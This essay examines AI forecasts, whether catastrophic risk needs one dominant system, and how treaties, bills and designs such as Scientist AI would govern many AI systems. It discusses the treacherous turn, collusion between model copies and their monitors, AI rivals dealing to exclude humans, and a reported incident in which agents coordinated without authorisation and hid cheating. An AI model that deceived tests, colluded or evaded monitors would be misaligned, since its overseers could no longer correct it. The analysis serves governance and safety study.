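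The delay might be short, because the copies could work on AI research. Lifland's median estimate of the time from automated coder to superintelligence is about two years, but he gives a 20% chance that it takes ten years or more. A larger model might need so much computing power per copy that its owner could run only a few at first, and the million copies would come later.

### What could delay it

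Lifland expects a shortage of data to lengthen the timeline a little. The AI Futures model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, which may be too optimistic where AI-generated data is a poor substitute for real data. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI models can produce new data by acting in simulations and in the real world. This approach works best for tasks such as programming, where a computer can test the result.

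Money sets a firmer limit. If spending on hardware grew 2.5 times a year, a company that spent $10 billion this year would have to spend about $95 trillion in ten years, nearly the world economy's entire annual output today. Chips also need electricity, and power stations take years to build. But better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given workload at least fourfold a year, and algorithms that need fewer calculations also use less power. Genewein and colleagues also think current investment in energy and data centres makes a thousandfold increase by the end of the decade credible. Shortages of money and power therefore seem more likely to slow growth in the 2030s than to stop it before then.

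Research may also get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Suppose each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, AI would climb one step a year. If growth fell to fourfold a year, each step would take about 20 months. The usual counter-argument is that AI will do more of the research itself. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cautiously judges that, once AI has automated AI research, the bottlenecks "don't clearly seem strong enough" to prevent very rapid improvement.

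Some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many researchers there are. The AI Futures Project recently found that it had left one such delay out of its model, the time needed to train a new AI after someone finds a better algorithm. Including it made very fast progress less likely. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, also allows a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the step from automated coder to expert-level AI take at least six months. Drug trials and new factories take far longer. Epoch AI argues that few people have estimated how long specific technologies would take even with a billion expert-level AIs. One exception is Damon Binder, who found that a solar power system built by abundant robots could double in size in weeks. Slow experiments therefore matter more for what superintelligence could do in the physical world than for when an AI passes a test of cognitive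 ability.

People could also choose to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the accompanying scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030. The main objection is that whoever slows down alone may be overtaken, so the plan depends on action by both the American and Chinese governments. The project's current forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown would mean later dates than the project gives.

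According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo generally responds to talk of bottlenecks by saying that people who predicted AI progress was about to stall have a terrible record. That record is a good reason to distrust the next confident prediction of a stall, but it is weaker evidence about limits that AI spending has not yet reached, such as the size of the world economy.

### A question that both sides could accept

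Vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. To make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" easier to test, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term precisely, then puts the chance of such AI arriving by early 2027 at about 6%. Similarly precise definitions could separate forecasts of when AI will have broad capabilities from forecasts of when a single system will have all of them.

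The question could be: *By 31 December 2035, will AI do at least as well as teams of human specialists on at least 190 of 200 test projects?* It would need these rules:

- An independent body draws the projects at random from paid, non-physical work in all major occupations. Clients must have commissioned the work after the AI's training ended.
- The human specialists come from the top tenth of their professions and use only tools that were on sale in 2020.
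- Nobody helps the AI between the brief and the delivery, except that the client answers questions as it would for any contractor. Ordinary software is allowed.
- Three specialists compare the two results without knowing which is which. They can inspect the working files, and the majority decides.
- The AI's work costs no more than five times as much as the human team's.

The question would have two versions, resolved separately. The "any systems" version would allow any AI systems to do the work. The "one system" version would add the requirement that a single set of weights did all of the AI's work on all 200 projects, though any number of copies could run. For example, a specialised model for protein shapes would be allowed only in the "any systems" version.

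An AI that was only as good as the specialists would lose many of the close comparisons, so 190 successes would require a clear lead. Even so, passing the test would not establish superintelligence, because the judges have to be able to recognise good work. Forecasters would give a date for each version and the chance that governments deliberately delay it. People who expect a market of specialised services should predict a gap of many years between the two dates, while those who expect one general model to overtake the specialists should predict almost no gap.

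## Does the danger depend on there being one system?

If collections of AI systems overtake human specialists years before any single system does, people need to know which of those events is the dangerous one. The best-known argument that superintelligence could wipe out humanity concerns one AI far ahead of all others, but only part of that argument depends on there being a single AI. Other dangers could arise even if no system ever gets ahead of the rest.

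### The classic argument, step by step

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), the philosopher Gregor Betz reduces the core of the argument to three premises. A superintelligence could take control of all the Earth's resources. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, so it could be brilliant and still pursue something worthless (the orthogonality thesis). And almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources (the instrumental convergence thesis). For example, an AI built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips would both do better with more computers and electricity. People also need land and energy, and an AI with the wrong goal might take them.

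Developers would presumably test the AI before releasing it. But Bostrom argues that an AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well during the tests, and to act on those goals only once it was too strong for anyone to stop. He calls this the "treacherous turn".

| Step | Does it need one system far ahead of the rest? |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research, and the leading project pulls away | Yes. Fast research could also lift many systems together |
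| The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage | Yes, or a group that acts as one |
| High intelligence does not guarantee good goals | No |
| Most goals give a reason to gather resources | No, but the system must pursue a goal persistently |
| An AI with bad goals behaves well until it is strong | No |
| Nobody can correct the AI afterwards | No. Many systems together could also be too strong to correct |

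Betz's first premise also depends on the lead, because two rivals that could each seize everything would stand in each other's way.

Even the steps that need a single leader don't need that leader to be a single program. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. According to the EA Forum's entry, a world government would qualify, since humanity only has to behave roughly like a coherent agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues, by analogy with corporations, that groups of AI agents can also behave this way. The million copies in case B could therefore hold a decisive strategic advantage if they followed one plan, while the single model in case A would not hold one if it had three equally strong rivals.

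A lead is more decisive when progress is faster. If ability doubles every year, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable, but if ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore have more reason to worry about a single winner than people who expect steady progress.

Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that superintelligence might well cause human extinction but doesn't share their near-certainty. He thinks superintelligent AI might turn out to be a worthy descendant of humanity, and that people might design it to be humble, cautious and "multilateral".

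Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the classic argument, doesn't think the danger depends on there being one system. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he argues that having many equally powerful AIs with different goals would not save humanity, partly because they might cooperate well enough to function as one.

### How far ahead an AI would have to be

Some people who worry about AI most fear "overwhelming superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses humanity as a whole, or that could quickly improve itself until it did. An AI that was slightly better than the best expert in every field would not qualify. It would face eight billion people, who run the armies, the power stations and the data centre it depends on. By this standard, case A is not necessarily a mortal threat.

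But humanity rarely acts together, so AI would more realistically face only the people who notice the problem and can agree on a response in time. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and helped bring down an empire of millions. The Spaniards were no cleverer than the Aztecs, but they had steel, horses, tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox, which they had not planned to use.

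Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, also sets a lower bar. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he argues that if AI systems attacked humanity, they could defeat the whole world's combined forces, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines many systems that plan and do research about as well as people and coordinate with one another, which is close to case B. A million such systems running day and night would work as many hours as 4.2 million people with a 40-hour week. Karnofsky leaves the question of why AIs would attack for later, so this essay supports only the claim about what they could do.

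A single dangerous skill might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that could only design pathogens would fail every definition of AGI, but it could still help to kill a large part of humanity. If the resulting collapse cut off its electricity, it would never have dominated the world, and so never have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Breadth matters more if an AI is to outlast humanity, because it would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, which a narrow system couldn't do.

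### Power and intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these comparisons should be of power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than of intelligence. Modern humans can change the planet's climate, which our distant ancestors couldn't do, though the biological differences between us are small. The extra power came from knowledge and tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool.

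Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to disaster into two steps. AI that becomes more capable may gain power, and AI with enough power may escape human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume the first step will happen, and try to give powerful AI good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising, but think people can prevent more capable AI from gaining power.

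Even a brilliant AI economist can't set interest rates unless a central bank gives it the authority. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they wield real power. Organisations also try new systems on small jobs first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off before anyone let it run a factory.

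For these reasons Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is, not that the risk is small. Astronomers once gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, which was a reasonable estimate until further measurements settled the question.

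Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different things, but people hand power to capable systems because they gain by doing so. The two say that if a person had to approve every decision an AI made, the person would either approve decisions without scrutiny or lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect audits and monitoring to keep people in control instead. But according to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, Narayanan has also described a foreseeable future in which chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If an executive always took the AI's advice, the AI would be the one modifying the environment, even though the executive still held the office.

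Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks, failed. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. A slow loss of human influence would resemble the harms of social media much more than a car crash.

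The treacherous turn is a problem for their account too, since an AI that behaved well until it was trusted would pass every trial before then. They see deception as an engineering problem, in which developers have the advantage that they can examine a system's insides. They also doubt that AI will often be much more capable than people using AI, though they count chess among the few exceptions. Since they wrote, mathematics has begun to look like another exception. Claude went well beyond Alpöge in proving the Riemann hypothesis, and a person in that position can't easily check what the AI is doing.

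### Losing influence without a takeover

People could gradually give up power without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) begins by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions need people. About 60% of America's GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Even a dictatorship has a reason to keep its taxpayers and soldiers healthy and reasonably content if it depends on them.

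If AI did the work, that second protection would disappear, and the first might follow:

1. Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms where people check each one.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, so people's spending shapes less of the economy.
3. Governments raise more of their money from AI profits and depend less on their citizens.
4. AI firms use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.
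5. People end up without the resources to change course, and perhaps without enough to live on.

People might be better off at first. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of all spending falls from 100% to 20%. People are then twice as rich as before. But four-fifths of demand comes from AI systems and the businesses that run them, which can outbid anyone who wants land for farms or houses if they want it for data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence "relative disempowerment" and the later stage, in which people struggle to afford necessities, "absolute disempowerment". They include a simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so workers' pay might give them little warning.

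Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

All of this could happen in Case C, the market of specialised services. People could end up powerless even if each service did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, which no single agent or event causes. The risk arises during the transition to advanced AI, but it builds up over time like a state risk.

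*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. People who lose their jobs still have votes, which they could use early, before the fourth step has gone far. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures spill over from one institution to another. Competition between countries would presumably add to these pressures, since a country that kept people in charge might fall behind its neighbours.

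It is also unclear who would end up with the power. If AI services kept obeying their owners, a small group of people would rule everybody else. That would be terrible for most of humanity, but it is different from rule by AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners would also lose control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. This is plausible for financial markets but less obvious for laws or wars, which people can decide to delay.

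### Rivals that make a deal

Many powerful AIs might keep each other in check. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a possible future in which different AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance, instead of one AI winning outright. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that such variety would reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* objects that the AIs could respect those checks among themselves and still treat humans as an unchecked government would. Rival European powers did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, when they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without including any African ruler.

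Rival AIs might prefer a deal to a war. Suppose two equally strong AIs each want all the world's resources, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of those resources. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting would get each of them 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the resources on average. A peaceful split would get each of them 50%, but it would leave nothing for humans unless humans had something to bargain with.

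The AIs might not even need to negotiate. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares them to two friends who need the same false alibi. If the friends know each other well enough, each can guess which story the other will tell. Superintelligent AIs might predict each other in this way, and people would be left out because they couldn't predict the AIs. But each AI would have to model a mind as complicated as its own, built by a different company, and stake its future on its prediction.

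Deals can also fail. If each AI in the example wrongly believed it had a 70% chance of winning, it would expect 0.7 × 80% = 56% from a war, and both would choose to fight. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, calls catastrophic bargaining failure a risk unique to worlds with several advanced AI systems, and argues that aligning the systems would not be enough to remove it. Two AIs could each serve their own country faithfully and still start a war that neither country wanted. A singleton would have no rival to fight, so in this respect many systems are more dangerous than one.

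### Competing services and identical copies

Drexler denies that comprehensive AI services would merge into one agent. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how an organisation could use superintelligent AI without trusting any one part of it. Several models propose competing plans, others criticise the plans, and people choose one. Specialised systems then carry it out in pieces, each with a limited budget and authority, while monitors look for problems. Collusion would require the parts to share an improper goal, so Drexler gives them opposing jobs, different training and limited communication.

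He accepts that systems which persistently pursued unbounded goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but he argues that high capability doesn't require such goals. For example, a system whose task is to finish a bridge design by Friday, within budget, has no reason to acquire resources far beyond what the design requires.

The plan is much less secure if the parts are copies of one model, as in case B. The planner, the critic and the monitor would have different instructions but the same weights. If training had given the planner a hidden goal, the monitor would probably have it too. An organisation could buy its monitor from another company, but the two companies' models might have learned from much of the same text.

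Identical copies of a system would not necessarily cooperate, though. Copies that all want the same change in the world have a reason to work together, but copies that each want a high score for their own task may not. For example, a monitor that earned its score by catching cheats would have a strong reason to report a copy of itself that cheated.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how many OpenAI agents coordinated in July 2026 in ways that nobody had authorised. The incident shows that agents can start working together without a designer or owner telling them to, and that a group of instances can be dangerous even if no single one would be. It does not show that the agents had a long-term plan. According to the Alignment Forum post *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, they were apparently trying to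 score well on the task in front of them, which is less frightening than an ambitious goal shared by every instance. The post still considers this kind of misalignment a serious threat, because more capable agents with the same motive might eventually find that the surest way to score well was to disempower the people who set the task.

The important question for Drexler's argument is whether another copy of the model, acting as a monitor, would have reported the agents or helped to hide what they were doing. The post describes the answer as unknown. All the agents came from OpenAI, so the incident also can't show how services from different firms would behave. It is a warning about case B and only indirect evidence about case C.

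### Services in the wrong hands

Drexler lists human misuse among the remaining risks, along with deceptive AI and systems that exploit flaws in their instructions. He treats all of these as problems of engineering and governance, not inevitable results of capability. Misuse doesn't require an AI with goals of its own, because a customer with bad intentions can use a service that does whatever its customer pays for.

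Dividing work among services can make misuse harder to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a fraudster who sends personalised emails to a company's staff. The fraudster asks for public information about the employees in one request and a persuasive message in another. Neither request is malicious in itself, and a model that receives only the second can't distinguish fraud from marketing. In case C, a criminal could buy the information and the message from different firms, so that neither firm saw enough to be suspicious.

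A single system that handled the whole project could more easily recognise the crime and refuse. But its owner could order it to cooperate, and if the system had a decisive strategic advantage, whoever controlled it would have that advantage too. A market of services spreads the means to do harm among many customers, while case A could give one company or government more power over everyone else than any ruler has ever had.

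## Which control proposals are built for a single system?

Officials can control only what they can identify, such as a model, a company or a data centre. Several well-known proposals define superintelligence broadly enough to include a group of AI systems, but their rules mostly apply to one model or one project at a time. If superhuman ability comes from a million copies of an expert-level model (case B) or a market of specialised services (case C), some of those rules would not cover it.

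### A ban and a draft treaty

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and has more than 71,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full wording.

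"All humans" could mean each human separately or all of humanity working together. Case A, the single model that outdoes every expert, meets the first standard but might fail the second. Case B might fail the first and meet the second, since no copy outperforms the best expert but a million copies might outdo any human organisation. The ambiguity probably matters little here, because the statement's declared aim is to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

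A treaty needs a more exact definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. It defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

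The limits count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training:

- No new training run may exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect may not exceed 10<sup>23</sup>.
- Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

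The rule on chips makes the rules on training enforceable. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can realistically perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At that speed, they would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small, undeclared cluster could therefore train a minor model in secret, but training a banned one would be very slow.

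The treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability threefold each year. The transformer architecture behind today's language models alone achieved a 7.2-fold reduction. If such progress continued, a fixed limit would permit more dangerous models every year, until home computers could train them. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limit meaningful.

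### Old models and permitted services

The draft lets people keep running existing models, so it is strongest if superintelligence has to be a new and larger model, and weaker if people can assemble superintelligence from the existing ones.

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, simply running existing AIs did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now out of date. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development a year later. A treaty signed today would have to deal with existing models that can do much of the research it restricts.

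They anticipated the problem and cite it as a reason to act early. Once a dangerous model exists, they argue, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive monitoring.

The rule on chips would still help with case B. If each copy needs one H100, a million copies would fill 62,500 clusters of 16, at a cost of about $31 billion. Splitting them up would not make them legal, because the draft treats chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster. The copies would have to run in monitored facilities, where the treaty's technical body could limit the chips' speed or require their owners to switch them off. But inspectors would need to distinguish a million copies serving ordinary customers from a million working on one forbidden project, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

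The draft encourages something like case C. It permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, and the technical body may allow safe applications to exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. If Drexler is right that services can together provide superintelligent capability, the treaty might permit most of those services.

The draft would probably not permit every service in Drexler's model, because the model depends on services that develop other services, and the draft restricts research that would move general-purpose AI towards superintelligence. The head of the technical body could also tighten the rules immediately for up to thirty days if delay posed a security risk. These powers are useful only if somebody notices that services that seem harmless separately have become dangerous together.

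### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would rather restrict a combination of properties. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he treats an AI as most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. AlphaFold is extremely capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive.

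Aguirre proposes light rules for systems strong in one of the three properties, stricter rules for those strong in two, and the strictest for those strong in all three. Developers of the last group would also face much heavier legal liability. He adds absolute limits of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running it.

The definitions in Keep the Future Human allow superintelligence to be a group of AI systems. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without needing help or oversight. Superintelligence must also outperform collective human expertise. As a minimal example, Aguirre suggests many AGIs that run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

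His restrictions would cover case B because each copy is fairly autonomous, general and intelligent, so a regulator could act on the model before anyone ran a million copies of it. The services in case C would be harder to restrict because none is general. A toxicology service and a trial-planning service might each be autonomous and highly intelligent, and so fall under the intermediate rules, even though the market as a whole had all three properties.

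Aguirre could reply that narrow, controllable tools are what he wants people to build. A person who used them to develop a drug would supply the generality and much of the autonomy. The difficulty arises when software, rather than a person, coordinates the tools. If Ngo is right that a coordinator needs a broad understanding of the world, the software would probably have all three properties, and Aguirre's strictest rules would apply to it. But if bounded services can share the coordinator's job too, as Drexler argues, there might be no component covered by those rules.

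### An AI that explains but does not act

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would understand the world far better than people do but have no goals. They fear superintelligent agents, which combine that understanding with goals and the ability to act on them.

Scientist AI has two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The system should consider several theories when the evidence does not show which is right, so that it can report how uncertain it is. Scientists could use it to study diseases or to work out how to make AI safer.

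It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent did anything, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm. In simplified form, for a proposed action *a* and the available data *D*, the estimate is

*P*(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> *P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(harm | *a*, *T*).

The sum covers every theory *T*, weighted by its probability given the data. Suppose an agent wants to release a modified bacterium to clean up an oil spill. A theory with a 90% probability implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and a rival theory with a 10% probability implies a 5% chance. The combined chance is 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%. If the limit were 0.1%, the guardrail would block the release, even though the chance of harm under the more probable theory does not exceed that limit.

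The design works best if danger comes from identifiable actions by an identifiable agent. In the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there may be no such action. One firm that replaces its accountants with AI does no serious harm, so there would be no reason for a guardrail to stop it or the next firm that does the same. Several agents can also divide a harmful plan into harmless-looking pieces. A guardrail could account for the other agents only if someone gave it information about what they were doing.

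People could also turn a non-agentic system into part of an agent. A user could ask which action would best increase a company's profits, have software carry out the answer, tell the system the result and ask again. The whole loop would be an agent, even though the Scientist AI inside it only answered questions. Preventing this would require rules about how people use the system, because the model's design alone would not be enough.

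### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to physical strikes on data centres if necessary. Because every state would expect this, none would have much to gain from trying.

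This requires a project that rivals can see and attack, and some agreement about what would provoke them. A national effort to train case A fits these conditions well. Case B would also need large data centres, but a state might run its million copies on strategic research in the same buildings that served its banks and hospitals the week before. In case C, the lead would belong to a country's whole economy. A rival would have to attack thousands of firms, including some of its own suppliers, and could not identify the day when the bid for dominance began.

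Defenders of the strategy can answer that nobody has to recognise superintelligence itself, because the paper focuses especially on fully automated AI research. Such research could let one state quickly gain a large lead, and it would probably be concentrated in a few very large data centres. This answer is good if superintelligence arrives through self-improvement, but much weaker if capability spreads gradually through many industries.

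A mistaken definition could do more harm here than in the other proposals. A government that mistakes a rival's commercial data centre for a bid for dominance could start a war, whereas a regulator who misclassifies a model may delay a useful product.

### What the bills say

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites research finding that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, and policymakers by human-like performance. American bills that define superintelligence also base their definitions on human performance.

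In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that somebody could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
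- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The bill does not specify which humans the AI must match. To "match" humans is also a much lower standard than to "far exceed" them, as most researchers' definitions require, so an AGI with enough autonomy and some ability to modify itself might meet the bill's definition.

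The bill's definition of superintelligence refers to "artificial intelligence" in general, which a court could perhaps apply to a collection of systems. But the bill's duties fall on developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system". The bill defines a system as "a particular model, program, or tool" and covers only those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Case C could therefore meet the definition of superintelligence while none of its developers had any duties.

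The consequences of that gap would be limited, because the bill does not ban superintelligence. It would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who failed to comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence, with nationalisation among the options.

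In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make developing or deploying superintelligence a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". AI systems also qualify if they could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

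*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's own text, unlike the summary, requires a system to *beat* human performance in *most* domains or tasks. A model's legality could depend on this difference. A model that equalled a typical professional in thirty fields out of a hundred might meet the summary's definition but not the one Stan reports.

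The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

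Reason has a strong point about deception. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating. But supporters could reply that a ban must take effect before superintelligence exists, so it has to cover some of the abilities that lead up to it. Under the sponsors' summary, a new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a model with one of these traits might not have to be destroyed. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

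The Hugging Face attack is also an odd example for a law about a single system, since more than a thousand agents took part. Under federal law, a singular word in a statute normally includes the plural, so "an artificial intelligence system" might cover several systems. A court would still have to decide whether prosecutors could combine the abilities of systems owned by different firms. The disempowerment test is more promising because the summary uses the plural and describes what the AI could do instead of comparing it with a person. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that systems working together count as one.

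Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse unless its sponsors reintroduce it. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a similar ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

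### Why the rules count computing power

The laws already in force do not use the word "superintelligence". The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to "frontier" models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

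| Proposal or law | Training operations | What happens above that number |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10<sup>22</sup> | Inspectors must approve the training |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Pause until a new department has set rules |
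| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | The developer must meet transparency and incident-reporting duties, which are heavier for large companies |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | The developer must join the federal testing programme |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can calculate the number of training operations in advance from the model's size and the amount of data. An inspector can then compare that figure with the number of chips and how long they run.

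Chips are also relatively easy to trace. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Numerical limits also have a precedent in arms control. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for argument than a ban on "large" tests would have.

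The right limit is much less clear. Aguirre's ban starts at a thousand times as many operations as Scher and colleagues' ban. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the lower limit a little over six years from now would be about as capable as one trained at the higher limit today. If they became six times as efficient each year, the newer estimate that Genewein and colleagues report, closing that gap would take less than four years.

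### How capability could stay below a threshold

A threshold for each model can miss capability that comes from many models together. Suppose fifty firms each train a specialised model with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The total is 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the EU's threshold, but each model is at only a twentieth of that threshold. Even the draft treaty would not ban these models automatically, although every firm would need approval from the treaty's inspectors.

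Thresholds based on training also ignore how many copies somebody runs. Imagine a model with 100 billion parameters whose training took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the EU threshold. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. A million copies that each produce 50 tokens a second would therefore perform

1,000,000 × 50 × 2 × 100 billion = 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second.

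The copies would use as much computing power in just over ten days as the entire training run did, but the model's legal status would be the same as if its owner ran a single copy. They would also stay within Aguirre's separate limit on running a system, because they would use only a tenth of what it allows.

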